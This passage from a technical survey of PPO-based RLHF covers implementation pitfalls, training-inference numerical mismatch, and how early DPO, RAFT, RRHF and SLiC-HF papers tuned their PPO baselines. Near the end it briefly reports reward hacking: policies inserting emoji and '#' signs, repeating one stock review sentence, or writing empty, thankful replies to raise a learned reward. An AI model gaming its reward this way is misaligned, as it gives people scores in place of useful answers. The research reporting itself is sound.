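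Huang and colleagues found this difference in 2023 while reproducing OpenAI's 2019 code in PyTorch. They saved the prompts, responses and rewards from the original TensorFlow program, trained their own version on the same data, and compared the policies after two epochs.

| Measurement | OpenAI's TensorFlow code | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow's formula in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate KL from the sampling policy | 0.00037 | 0.00237 | 0.00037 |
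| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% | 0.52% |
| Largest probability ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest probability ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the KL was about six times as large and clipping was 4.4 times as frequent. Changing only the optimiser's formula nearly restored the original figures (last column), so the formula caused most of the difference.

The two optimisers performed about equally well on GPT-2, but on the larger GPT-2 XL, PyTorch's version caused much bigger spikes in the reward and in the KL divergence from the reference model. With one seed, the KL reached 17.5, nearly three times the adaptive controller's target of 6. This may be because individual parameters in larger models tend to have smaller gradients, and the two formulas differ most when gradients are small. Both formulas appear in the original Adam paper, so neither library has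 a bug, and copying $\varepsilon$ from one to the other produces no warning.

### Dropout, temperature and missing endings

PPO also needs the code to compute the probabilities the policy used when it sampled. Dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, switches off a random part of the network each time it processes text, so the same token gets a different probability each time, even with identical weights. Suppose a token's probability is 0.30 when the code stores the old probabilities and 0.23 when the first gradient step begins. The ratio is then 0.77 before any update, and if the advantage is negative, the clip removes the token's gradient. The same noise makes the KL penalty unreliable. Huang and colleagues therefore disable dropout.

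A mistake with the sampling temperature is harder to see. Their summarisation project sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which means dividing every logit by 0.7 before computing probabilities. With only two possible tokens whose logits differ by 1, the policy picks the likelier one 80.7% of the time, but code that leaves out the division computes 73.1%. The old and new probabilities contain the same error, so the ratio still starts at 1.

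However, the gradient is wrong. Adding a constant to the advantages should have no effect on average, but here it shifts the more likely token's logit by an amount proportional to $0.807 - 0.731 = 0.076$. If the advantages are positive on average, the policy becomes more certain for no good reason. In an informal test on the 2019 tasks, Huang and colleagues found that leaving out the division made the KL rise faster than expected and performance get worse.

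Code can also mishandle the end of a response. Huang and colleagues' summarisation program always samples 53 tokens, then replaces everything after the first end-of-text token with padding. The reward model's score is valid only after that token, so a summary without one gets the fixed score of −1. This penalty also encourages the policy to finish within 53 tokens.

This remedy works only if the policy has learned to stop. Many programs use the same token for padding and for the end of the text. Because supervised fine-tuning leaves padding out of the loss, the model then isn't trained to produce the end-of-text token and often keeps writing. Sharing the token can also make the code read the wrong score. Huang and colleagues' code takes the score at the position just before the first padding token. If the end-of-text token counted as padding, the response ending "leave me alone?" would get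 0.24, the score after the question mark, instead of 0.65.

Programs usually pad short prompts on the left before generating, so they have to number the real tokens as if the padding were absent. Hugging Face's generation function already does this, and generation collapsed when Huang and colleagues also supplied their own position numbers. Other padding differences are harmless; for example, padding on the left instead of the right changed the 6.9B reward model's average score by only 0.0005.

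A bug can also stop learning. Haque and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights, and found that some library code silently marked those matrices as not trainable. The program kept sampling responses and computing losses, but the policy never changed. They fixed this by merging the matrices into the model and attaching new ones. When they tested the fix on a 70-million-parameter model, the reward still changed by only −0.075, well within the noise. Frozen weights and a policy that is failing to learn can both produce a flat reward, but comparing the weights before and after an update can tell them apart.

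### Why equal weights give different probabilities

In August 2025, Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out that when one program, such as vLLM, generates responses and another, such as Hugging Face Transformers, trains on them, the samples come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

The difference comes from rounding. Many systems store numbers in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore gives 1, and adding 0.003 again still gives 1. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078. The result of a sum thus depends on the order of addition, which can change with the batch size or with how a program divides the work across a graphics processor. Programs also differ in which intermediate results they round.

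Most of the resulting differences are tiny, but a few are large. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong, Ling and colleagues, 2026) traced one response from Qwen3-8B. After "The problem states", vLLM chose "that" as the most probable token, while the training program gave a 56% probability to a colon followed by a blank line.

Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, are especially sensitive to rounding errors. When two sub-networks have nearly equal routing scores, a rounding error can change which one the model uses, and therefore the computations that follow. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* found that extreme disagreements between the training and inference programs grew more common as the two chose different sub-networks at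 more layers.

In *LongCat-Next*, a few tokens often triggered collapse. Such a token could have a probability above 0.4 in the generation program but as little as 0.01 in the training program. By the training program's probabilities, it is noise that the policy should almost never have produced.

### Can the mismatch alone cause collapse?

Zhong and colleagues built a generation program, VeXact, whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. It uses the same model code and fixes the order of every sum. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on mathematics using REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that takes one step per batch and has no clip. When vLLM generated the text, performance began to fall after step 280, with the training reward dropping from 0.574 to 0.255 and the validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the two rewards rose to 0.753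 and 0.534. Since only the generation program differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch between vLLM's probabilities and the training program's caused the failure.

Clipping does not solve the problem. Suppose the generation program gives a token a probability of 0.40 and the training program gives it 0.30. There are two common ways to compute PPO's ratio:

- **Recomputation** takes the old probability from the training program. The ratio starts at $0.30/0.30 = 1$, so the loss ignores the mismatch.
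- **Bypass** takes the old probability from the generation program. The ratio starts at $0.30/0.40 = 0.75$, which is already outside the clip range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Zhong and colleagues compared VeXact, recomputation and bypass in GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputation, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and collapsed to almost zero after step 1,665. With bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed above zero. Runs with two other seeds and with a Llama model supported the same conclusion.

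Bypass uses the correct old probability but still computes gradients in the training program, so an update that raises a token's probability there may lower it in the generation program. In the first ten steps of a separate run, 17.3% of token probabilities moved opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

Under recomputation, the KL between successive policies gave no early warning. It stayed close to VeXact's for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling, because it compared the training program only with itself.

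### Correcting the mismatch with importance weights

Teams can also keep both programs and reweight the tokens. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the probabilities that the training and generation programs give to a sampled token before any update. The mismatch weight is

$$w_t = \frac{p_t}{q_t}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_t \times \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{p_t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{q_t}.$$

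Multiplying PPO's recomputed ratio by $w_t$ therefore gives the sample the correct overall weight. *QaRL* (2026) treats the two factors as separate corrections, with $w_t$ accounting for the difference between programs and PPO's ratio accounting for the policy's change since sampling. The training library verl also separates them, and its clip limits only the policy's change since sampling.

Exact weights can be very noisy because a few are huge. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* calculates that, in a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact weights raised an upper bound on the gradient's noise to more than 20 times its uncorrected value. Yao and colleagues therefore cap each weight, a method called truncated importance sampling. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, a workshop paper on the same method, reports that the cap stabilised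 training even when the generation program used much lower precision.

A fixed cap affects mostly tokens the policy was unsure about. To see why, let $d$ be the odds the training program gives a token divided by the odds the generation program gives it. Then

$$w_t = p_t + (1-p_t)\,d.$$

If $d = 3$, the weight is 2.8 for a token with $p_t = 0.1$ but only 1.02 for one with $p_t = 0.99$. A cap of 2 lowers only the first weight, even though the two programs' odds differ by the same factor for both tokens. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* found that the spread of $\log d$ hardly depends on the policy's confidence, and proposed limiting $d$ instead. This is the same as capping $w_t$ at $1 + \lambda(1-p_t)$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE.

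The method had the highest average over five mathematics benchmarks on all three mixture-of-experts models tested, but its performance depended on a small numerical detail. For very confident tokens, the cap is so close to 1 that rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities can trigger it. A lower limit of 0.005 on $1-p_t$ prevents this, and removing that limit cut the average score from 34.78 to 29.02.

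Other methods weight or reject whole responses based on the product of their token weights. The product corrects for the whole sequence, but its noise grows with length. If each token's log-weight varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over 10,000 tokens would have a standard deviation of 1, so the product would typically be off by a factor of about 2.7.

A single token can also dominate the product. If its two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.01, it multiplies the product by 0.025, which nearly removes an otherwise useful response from the update. This may be why some whole-response corrections lowered the reward in *LongCat-Next*. *LongCat-Next* instead applies a threshold to the difference between each token's two probabilities. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the best correction capped token weights and rejected the worst responses, and its reward stayed close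 to VeXact's.

### Does higher precision solve the problem?

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) switched from BF16 to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses 10 of them for precision where BF16 uses 7, so its numbers are eight times as closely spaced. However, its largest value is only about 66,000, while BF16's is about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. With FP16, they measured a mismatch between training and inference about 24 times smaller over whole responses.

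The training test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20% to 80% of the time. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. The table gives peak training accuracy, with separate figures for the verl and Oat training libraries where available.

| Method | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
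| BF16, GRPO with capped token weights | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with whole-response weights, large ones rejected | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | Stable |

On the 2024 AIME, the stable BF16 method reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. The algorithms performed almost equally well with FP16, so tolerance of the mismatch accounted for much of the earlier difference between them. BF16 also failed in other settings. For example, LoRA training collapsed after about 600 steps, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama-family model became unstable after about 150. Both were stable with FP16.

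Small gradients can round to zero in FP16, so training programs multiply the loss by a large factor and divide the gradients by it afterwards. Very large models may also produce values beyond FP16's range. Keeping BF16 for training and generating in 32-bit precision (FP32) was also stable, but made generation nearly three times slower.

Qi and colleagues concluded that low precision was the root cause. Ke, Cai and Wang show that BF16 can be stable if the two programs round in the same places (*Where Rounding Happens Matters*, 2026). They varied whether each program was compiled. Compilation merges several operations into one, which can keep intermediate results in 32 bits and round only the final result. Without compilation, each operation rounds its result to BF16.

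Training was stable when the training and generation programs were both compiled and when neither was. When only one was compiled, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. If the training program was not compiled, turning off compilation for generation restored stability without increasing the precision of training.

Ke and colleagues then left the default vLLM program unchanged and changed only how the training program calculates RoPE, which encodes each token's position. They kept RoPE's intermediate results in 32 bits, as the compiled generation program does. This prevented collapse in all four Qwen-family models they trained and added only 0.9–2.0% to the training computation in the three they timed. But at fixed weights, it reduced the average KL between the programs by only 22%, 3% and 9% in the three models they measured.

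The average mismatch therefore poorly predicts whether a run will collapse. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some parts of the network may affect updates more than errors elsewhere, but they have not established why. Greater precision in some places can increase the mismatch. Using 32-bit intermediate results in another part of Qwen3-8B raised the KL from 0.00038 to 0.00042. The training experiments covered two mathematics datasets and one family of models, so other architectures may need changes in other places.

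None of these mismatch experiments trained a critic. Haque and colleagues used full PPO and reported a different numerical failure. In models with fewer than 200 million parameters, BF16 produced probability ratios above a million in the first few steps. They attributed this to subtracting two nearly equal log-probabilities and switched the whole PPO loop to 32-bit precision.

Rounding the final log-probabilities cannot fully explain ratios as large as a million. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two log-probabilities of that size changes their difference by at most 0.0625 and the ratio by about 6%. A ratio of a million requires a difference of about 13.8. Errors earlier in the network, or real changes in the policy, must have contributed. The ablation doesn't show which, because the run that failed numerically also lacked a reference model.

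## How was PPO tuned in papers that reported matching or beating it?

In April and May 2023, four papers introduced simpler alternatives to PPO and reported results that matched or beat it. The RAFT paper chose settings for its PPO baseline through a small search, the RRHF paper used settings published for another model, and the SLiC-HF paper used text from a PPO model that OpenAI had trained by 2020. The DPO paper compared its method with a tuned PPO on one task but had no working PPO model to compare with on another.

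### How the alternatives learn

These methods all train the model to favour good responses over bad ones, without a critic or PPO's clipped ratio. An example with one prompt and three responses of 20 tokens each shows how they differ.

| Response | Reward score | Log-probability of the response | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −24 | −1.2 |
| B | 1 | −18 | −0.9 |
| C | −1 | −20 | −1.0 |

Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy at all. It draws $n$ responses from the SFT model, scores them with the reward model and returns the best one, here A. Every answer a user sees therefore costs $n$ samples. The method also stays fairly close to the SFT model. If $u$ is the share of the SFT model's responses that score below a given one, the best of $n$ has density $n u^{n-1}$, and with no ties its KL divergence from the SFT model is

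$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is 3.9 for $n = 128$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}024$.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, turn best-of-n sampling into a training method, reward-ranked fine-tuning:

1. Sample $K$ responses to each prompt in a batch from the current policy.
2. Keep only the response with the highest reward for each prompt.
3. Fine-tune the policy on those responses, as if people had written them, and repeat until the reward stops rising.

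The language experiments used 2,048 prompts per round and 8, 16 or 32 responses per prompt. In the example, RAFT would train on A and discard B and C. Doubling every score or adding 5 to each would not change this, since A would still score highest. RAFT therefore avoids the reward-scale problems that make PPO's KL coefficient hard to set, unless the user adds RAFT's optional KL penalty.

RRHF also learns from the order of the other responses. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, use the average log-probability per token, $p_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/|y_i|$, as the policy's own score for response $y_i$, and minimise

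$$L_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}} \mid x).$$

The sum covers every pair in which response $j$ has the higher reward. A should rank above B and C, but the policy assigns it a lower likelihood than either, so those pairs add 0.3 and 0.2 to the loss. B already ranks above C, so that pair adds nothing. The last term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best response.

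SLiC-HF, which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, developed for summarisation, compares two responses at a time and demands a margin $m$ between them:

$$L_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; m - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big) - c\,\log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x).$$

With the paper's margin of 1, the loss when A is preferred to B is $1 + 24 - 18 = 7$. The loss reaches zero once A's log-probability is 1 higher than B's. The second term, with weight $c$, keeps the policy near the SFT model by training it on a human-written summary or on the best sample. The direct version takes its pairs from human comparisons of other models' summaries. The sample-and-rank version draws eight summaries from the SFT model and ranks them with a model trained on those comparisons.

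DPO does without a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, which is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the reward model's training loss, with the trained policy in place of the optimal one, gives

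$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l)\,]\big),$$

where $d(y)$ measures how much training has raised the log-probability of response $y$: its value under the trained policy minus its value under the reference model.

At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the loss for A over B is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training moves the log-probability of A from −24 to −22 and that of B from −18 to −21. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 5) \approx 0.47$, although A is still less likely than B. This is because DPO's loss depends on the change from the reference model, whereas SLiC-HF's comparison of A and B uses only their current probabilities. DPO's loss would also be 0.47 if A fell to −26 and B to −25. Both responses would then be less likely than before, and we couldn't tell from the loss which other responses had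 gained the probability.

Researchers often call all these methods "offline", meaning that they train on a fixed set of responses, but that isn't true of RAFT.

| Method | Explicit reward model? | Fresh samples during training? |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | Yes, every batch |
| RAFT | Yes | Yes, every round |
| RRHF, main version | Yes, or direct ratings | No, sampled once beforehand |
| SLiC-HF, sample and rank | Yes, or a pairwise ranking model | No, sampled once beforehand |
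| SLiC-HF, direct | No | No |
| DPO | No | No |
| Best-of-n | Yes | No training |

The term "reward-free" is just as loose. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), which reports that PPO surpasses the other methods in all its tests, classifies RRHF as reward-free, although RRHF's main experiments used a reward model. The table describes the original version of each method, and later variants of DPO also sample during training.

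### What a fair PPO baseline needs

A comparison that aims to show which algorithm is better, rather than which is easier to use, should meet six conditions:

- **The same starting model and reward model.** Otherwise a better model can win regardless of how it was optimised. A method without a reward model should learn from the same human comparisons.
- **A search over the learning rate and the KL coefficient.** A coefficient copied from another project may not suit the reward model.
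- **An adequate batch.** Small batches make whitened advantages noisy.
- **A sound start for the critic.** Its early errors distort the policy's first updates.
- **Several seeds.** Two of the four 1-billion-parameter runs by Huang and colleagues failed with identical settings.
- **Comparison at equal KL, or along the whole trade-off between reward and KL.** A policy can nearly always gain reward by moving further from the reference model.

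An experiment in the appendix of *RRHF* compared PPO with a version of RRHF that samples during training. The task was to complete film reviews positively, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without a KL penalty, RRHF scored 0.990, compared with 0.796 for PPO from an earlier project. But the RRHF model had learned to write "It's a great film and I highly recommend it to anyone" in response to different prompts. Perplexity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model's GPT-2 perplexity was 32.1, better than PPO's 42.9. With a KL coefficient of 0.1 for both methods, RRHF scored 0.635 and PPO scored 0.626.

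### What the papers claim and report

The DPO paper appears three times in the following tables because its PPO baseline differs by task. *AlpacaFarm*, whose PPO settings were described earlier, is a useful contrast because it aimed to compare existing methods.

| Comparison | Starting model and task | Evaluation | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | LLaMA and Alpaca, 7B; dialogue | Reward score; 100 human comparisons | Comparable to PPO |
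| SLiC-HF | T5, 770M; Reddit summaries | Crowdworkers | Competitive with PPO; one version better |
| RAFT | LLaMA, 7B; dialogue | Reward score, perplexity; GPT-4 and people on 100 prompts | Higher reward and better perplexity than PPO |
| DPO, sentiment | GPT-2 large; film reviews | True reward at each KL | Better than PPO at every KL |
| DPO, summaries | GPT-J, 6B; Reddit posts | GPT-4 and people | Better than PPO |
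| DPO, dialogue | Pythia, 2.8B | GPT-4 | Similar to or better than best-of-128 |
| *AlpacaFarm* | LLaMA, 7B; instructions | Simulated annotators and crowdworkers | PPO the best trained method, level with DPO in simulation |

The next table shows how each paper obtained its PPO baseline. Researchers may have tuned PPO without describing it, so an entry of "not reported" doesn't mean they tuned it badly.

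| Comparison | PPO code | PPO settings searched | Responses per PPO update | Repeated PPO runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | trlX | Search not reported; settings from another 6B model | Not reported | Not reported |
| SLiC-HF | None; released outputs of OpenAI's 6B model | None | 512, in OpenAI's project | None |
| RAFT | TRL, with LoRA | KL coefficient 0.01, 0.05, 0.1; learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵; 1 or 4 passes per batch | 2,048 | Not reported |
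| DPO, sentiment | TRL defaults, and a modified version | KL target 3, 6, 9, 12; further tuning without stated ranges | 1,024 in the modified version | 22 runs across all methods |
| DPO, summaries | trlX | None described in the main text | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |
| DPO, dialogue | None; a public PPO checkpoint | Prompts and sampling temperatures only | No training | No training |
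| *AlpacaFarm* | OpenAI's 2019 code, modified | KL coefficient and other settings | 512 | One score per method |

TRL and trlX are open-source libraries for training language models with reinforcement learning. Neither Yuan and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues report how they initialized PPO's critic. The AlpacaFarm critic was initialized from the reward model.

### Comparisons without a matching PPO run

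Zhao and colleagues trained no PPO model because, they say, implementing it correctly and finding the right settings would have been hard. Instead, they compared SLiC-HF's summaries with those that OpenAI had released from its 6-billion-parameter PPO policy. That policy may have been well tuned, since OpenAI had years of experience with the method. But the two systems also differed in almost everything besides the training method. SLiC-HF used a 770-million-parameter T5 model, whose architecture differs from that of OpenAI's model, and ranked its samples with an 11-billion-parameter model.

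The starting models were at least similar. Crowdworkers preferred the T5 SFT model's summaries to those of OpenAI's SFT model in 56% of comparisons, not a significant difference. They also preferred SLiC-HF to PPO in 56% of comparisons when SLiC-HF ranked its samples with an ordinary reward model. The lead was the same before and after preference training, so this is little evidence that either method improved its model more.

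When a pairwise ranking model replaced the reward model, SLiC-HF won 66% of comparisons with PPO, a significant difference. The ranking model, which compares two summaries directly, agreed with human choices 73.2% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the reward model. Better ranking may explain part of the gain, but so may length. SLiC-HF's summaries averaged 36.9 words, against 33.0 for PPO's, and among summaries of similar length the two systems did about equally well. The result is impressive for a model an eighth of the size, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the optimiser.

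For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues tested a published PPO model that other developers had trained on the same dataset, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Instead of training their own PPO model, they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough substitute for PPO's performance, and found that DPO matched or beat best-of-128.

The failed checkpoint shows that weak PPO models were in circulation in 2023, but not what PPO could have achieved on the task. Best-of-128 is a reasonable stand-in for PPO because it optimises the same kind of reward without the instability, but it isn't an upper limit on PPO's performance. Its KL divergence is at most about 3.9, and a PPO policy can diverge much further. In the AlpacaFarm experiments, human judges gave PPO a higher win rate than best-of-1,024.

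### Copied settings and a partial search

RRHF used the same starting models and reward model for its method and PPO, which makes its comparison fairer than SLiC-HF's in that respect. It tested each method on LLaMA and on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Higher (less negative) reward scores are better.

| Starting from Alpaca | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No further training | −1.18 |
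| PPO | −1.03 |
| RRHF, diverse beam search plus dataset responses | −1.03 |
| RRHF, random sampling plus dataset responses | −0.96 |
| RRHF, diverse beam search only | −1.08 |
| Best-of-4 | −0.97 |

Beam search looks for high-probability responses, and the diverse version tries to make them differ from one another. RRHF's main versions also learned from the two responses the dataset provides for each prompt, while PPO learned only from its own samples. Without those extra responses, RRHF scored 0.05 below PPO, a small gap given that three RRHF runs that used them ranged from −1.05 to −1.01. Human judges compared PPO with the RRHF version that used the extra responses and found no clear difference. RRHF won 27 comparisons, PPO won 25 and 48 were ties.

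The evidence therefore supports the claim in Yuan and colleagues' abstract that RRHF is comparable to PPO, but not a stronger one, partly because nobody knows how much a hyperparameter search would have raised PPO's score. Starting from plain LLaMA, RRHF had a larger lead in reward (−1.34 against −1.62), but its text had a perplexity of 67, compared with 43 for PPO and 21 before training. RRHF's higher reward may simply reflect more movement from the starting model.

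Dong and colleagues searched PPO's settings, but not widely. Their three KL coefficients were starting values for an adaptive controller, and their list of settings doesn't include the controller's KL target, which matters more for where a run ends up. More importantly, they trained only LoRA's small added matrices with PPO, but all 7 billion parameters with RAFT. They used LoRA because PPO without it ran out of memory on eight 48-gigabyte graphics cards. The LoRA settings also include a dropout of 0.05. If dropout was active during PPO's updates, it would have added noise to the probability ratio, which is why Huang and colleagues disable it.

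| Method | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.772 | 3.78 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.1 | 2.077 | 4.16 |
| PPO, KL coefficient 0.05 | 2.16 | 4.47 |
| RAFT, 8 responses per prompt | 2.143 | 3.92 |
| RAFT, 32 responses per prompt | 2.294 | 4.03 |

Perplexity here measures how well the policy still predicts the preferred responses in the dataset, so it roughly indicates how far the policy has moved from the SFT model. With 32 responses, RAFT has both a higher reward and a lower perplexity than either PPO run. Dong and colleagues also plotted reward against perplexity and found that RAFT's advantage appeared only above a reward of about 1.85. They concede that RAFT may not beat PPO for users who want only a slight change to the model.

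The human comparisons show how much PPO's settings could matter. Against PPO with a coefficient of 0.1, RAFT with 32 responses won 66 of 100 prompts and lost 14. Against PPO with 0.05, it won 44 and lost 32, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in five if the two were equally good. PPO didn't show the same improvement when GPT-4 judged the responses. RAFT won 65 to 32 in one comparison and 69 to 28 in the other.

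### Reward along the whole KL range

DPO's sentiment experiment comes closest to meeting the conditions for a fair baseline. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions for each of 25,000 film-review openings and used a sentiment classifier to label the six pairs in each set. The classifier also provided the true reward for evaluation. They trained PPO with four KL targets and DPO with four values of $\beta$, from 0.05 to 5, and measured reward and KL every 100 steps. DPO had a higher reward than PPO at every KL.

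The DPO paper also tested PPO with the true reward in place of a learned reward model, and DPO still achieved higher reward at the same KL. The two methods have the same objective, and a perfect optimiser given the true reward would reach the highest possible reward at each KL. PPO must therefore have failed to fully optimise the objective, and errors in a reward model can't explain the gap.

The experiment doesn't show whether more tuning would have closed the gap. Normalising rewards and using larger batches were sensible changes to PPO, but the ranges of the further search are not stated. The 22 runs were spread over all the methods, which allowed only about one run per setting. The prompts were also only two to eight tokens long, and GPT-2 large has fewer than a billion parameters.

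On summarisation, DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, each at its best sampling temperature. In direct comparisons between the two, the outcome depended on the judge:

| Judge | Share preferring DPO to PPO |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked which summary covers the important points better | 47% |
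| GPT-4, also asked for concision | 54% |
| People | 58% |

Rafailov and colleagues added the request for concision because GPT-4 otherwise favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. The human result supports DPO, with a standard error of about 3 points if the 272 judgements were independent. DPO also did better on news articles, beating the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. The main text describes no hyperparameter search for PPO on this task, so these results show only that DPO beat one particular PPO policy. DPO's $\beta$ was barely tuned either, so its score might also have been higher.

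### How a tuned PPO did in AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* used preferences from simulated annotators to tune every method it trained, then retrained several of them on human preferences. Each method started from the same LLaMA SFT model and was scored by its win rate against OpenAI's Davinci003 on 805 instructions.

| Method | Simulated preferences | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
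| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
| Best-of-1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Expert iteration here means fine-tuning once on the best-of-n responses, which is close to a single round of RAFT. It trailed PPO by 9.4 points with human preferences, or about four standard errors. This is good evidence that a tuned PPO can beat one round of training on the best samples, but weaker evidence that it can beat RAFT, which repeated the process for 10 to 18 rounds and sampled from an improved policy each time. PPO's 4.4-point lead over best-of-1,024 is less than two standard errors. The standard errors account for the limited number of test instructions but not for variation between training runs.

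Response length may explain part of PPO's lead. Its responses averaged 637 characters, compared with 278 for the SFT model and 570 for best-of-16, and both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators tended to prefer longer answers.

The ranking also depended on how noisy the preferences were. The standard simulation used 13 different annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices to imitate disagreement between people. When the preferences came from a single, more consistent GPT-4 prompt, best-of-1,024 did much better than PPO. The labels can therefore change how a method compares with PPO, even when PPO's settings stay the same.

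DPO's tie with PPO is the result most favourable to the simpler methods. DPO used the default $\beta$ of 0.1 and one pass over 10,000 comparisons, while PPO needed a reward model, a critic, 20,000 additional prompts and changes to the standard code. If the two also tied on human preferences, many teams would have little reason to choose PPO.

### What is it worth to need less tuning?

Ease of use was always part of the case for the alternatives to PPO, along with quality. A team with one set of GPUs and a few days needs to know which method will produce a good model within those limits. PPO with default settings is a legitimate baseline for that purpose, as long as the conclusion is about ease of use.

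The savings can be large. Training PPO with every combination of their three KL coefficients, two learning rates and two numbers of passes would have taken Dong and colleagues 12 runs. Their fastest PPO configuration took 8.7 hours, so the full search would have taken at least 104 hours. One RAFT run with 32 responses took about seven hours. Zhao and colleagues estimate that SLiC-HF needs a quarter of PPO's memory for model weights during training. SLiC-HF can also generate all its samples in parallel, because the model that generates them doesn't change.

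Lower memory use can also improve results by making room for a more accurate reward model. The hardware that forced Dong and colleagues to use LoRA for PPO also limited them to a 3-billion-parameter reward model, which matched about 76% of human choices. A 13-billion-parameter model matched 82%, and RAFT could have used it because RAFT loads only one model at a time. Using the same reward model for both methods isolates the effect of the optimiser, but it leaves out this practical advantage of RAFT.

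There are also theoretical reasons to expect DPO to be less sensitive than PPO. Rafailov and colleagues point out that $\beta \log Z(x)$ acts as a baseline for each prompt, and that leaving it out can make PPO's gradient very noisy. A critic can estimate the term but may be hard to train, and some earlier projects estimated it roughly from the score of a single human-written response. DPO avoids this problem because the term cancels within each pair of responses. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) still lists lower complexity and greater stability as DPO's main attractions.

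Dong and colleagues tested sensitivity by adding random noise to the rewards. PPO then learned much more slowly and ended with a lower true reward, while RAFT was barely affected. However, they ran this test without subtracting a constant from the rewards, which they say usually makes PPO more stable. That choice could explain part of PPO's difficulty.

The simpler methods also need some tuning. With SLiC-HF's direct version, summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues had to use a ranking model to pick a good checkpoint. RRHF did worse when its ranking term had 10 or 100 times the weight. RAFT's results depend on the number of responses and the sampling temperature.

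These methods can also exploit a reward model's errors. When Dong and colleagues trained with a weak reward model based on GPT-2, RAFT's score on a better reward model rose and then fell sharply. An earlier reward model gave higher scores to responses with emoji and the "#" sign, and RAFT's policy soon began to insert them at random. But Dong and colleagues could see this problem in the selected responses and filter it out before the next round.

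When RRHF sampled responses during training, its reward rose to 0.34, but the responses became friendly and empty, with repeated thanks. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 restored sensible text and gave a reward of −0.86, better than PPO's −1.03. This version needed a reference model and a KL coefficient to tune, so it lost much of the simplicity that Yuan and colleagues had aimed for.

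Some recent PPO experiments document their baselines better than these early papers did. The 2026 EasyPPO comparison, for example, gave every method the same critic warm-up and repeated one experiment for two of them. But all its methods had a critic, so it doesn't show whether newer comparisons of PPO with DPO or RAFT, which have none, are fairer.

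## What happens when PPO is tuned with care?

In 2024, Xu and colleagues asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while the most successful commercial assistants used PPO. Three changes to PPO raised its performance on hard coding problems from well below the SFT model's to well above it. The same changes made almost no difference on dialogue, because PPO already outperformed competing methods there.

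### A baseline that made the model worse

The experiments covered two tasks with learned rewards and two with rewards from running code.

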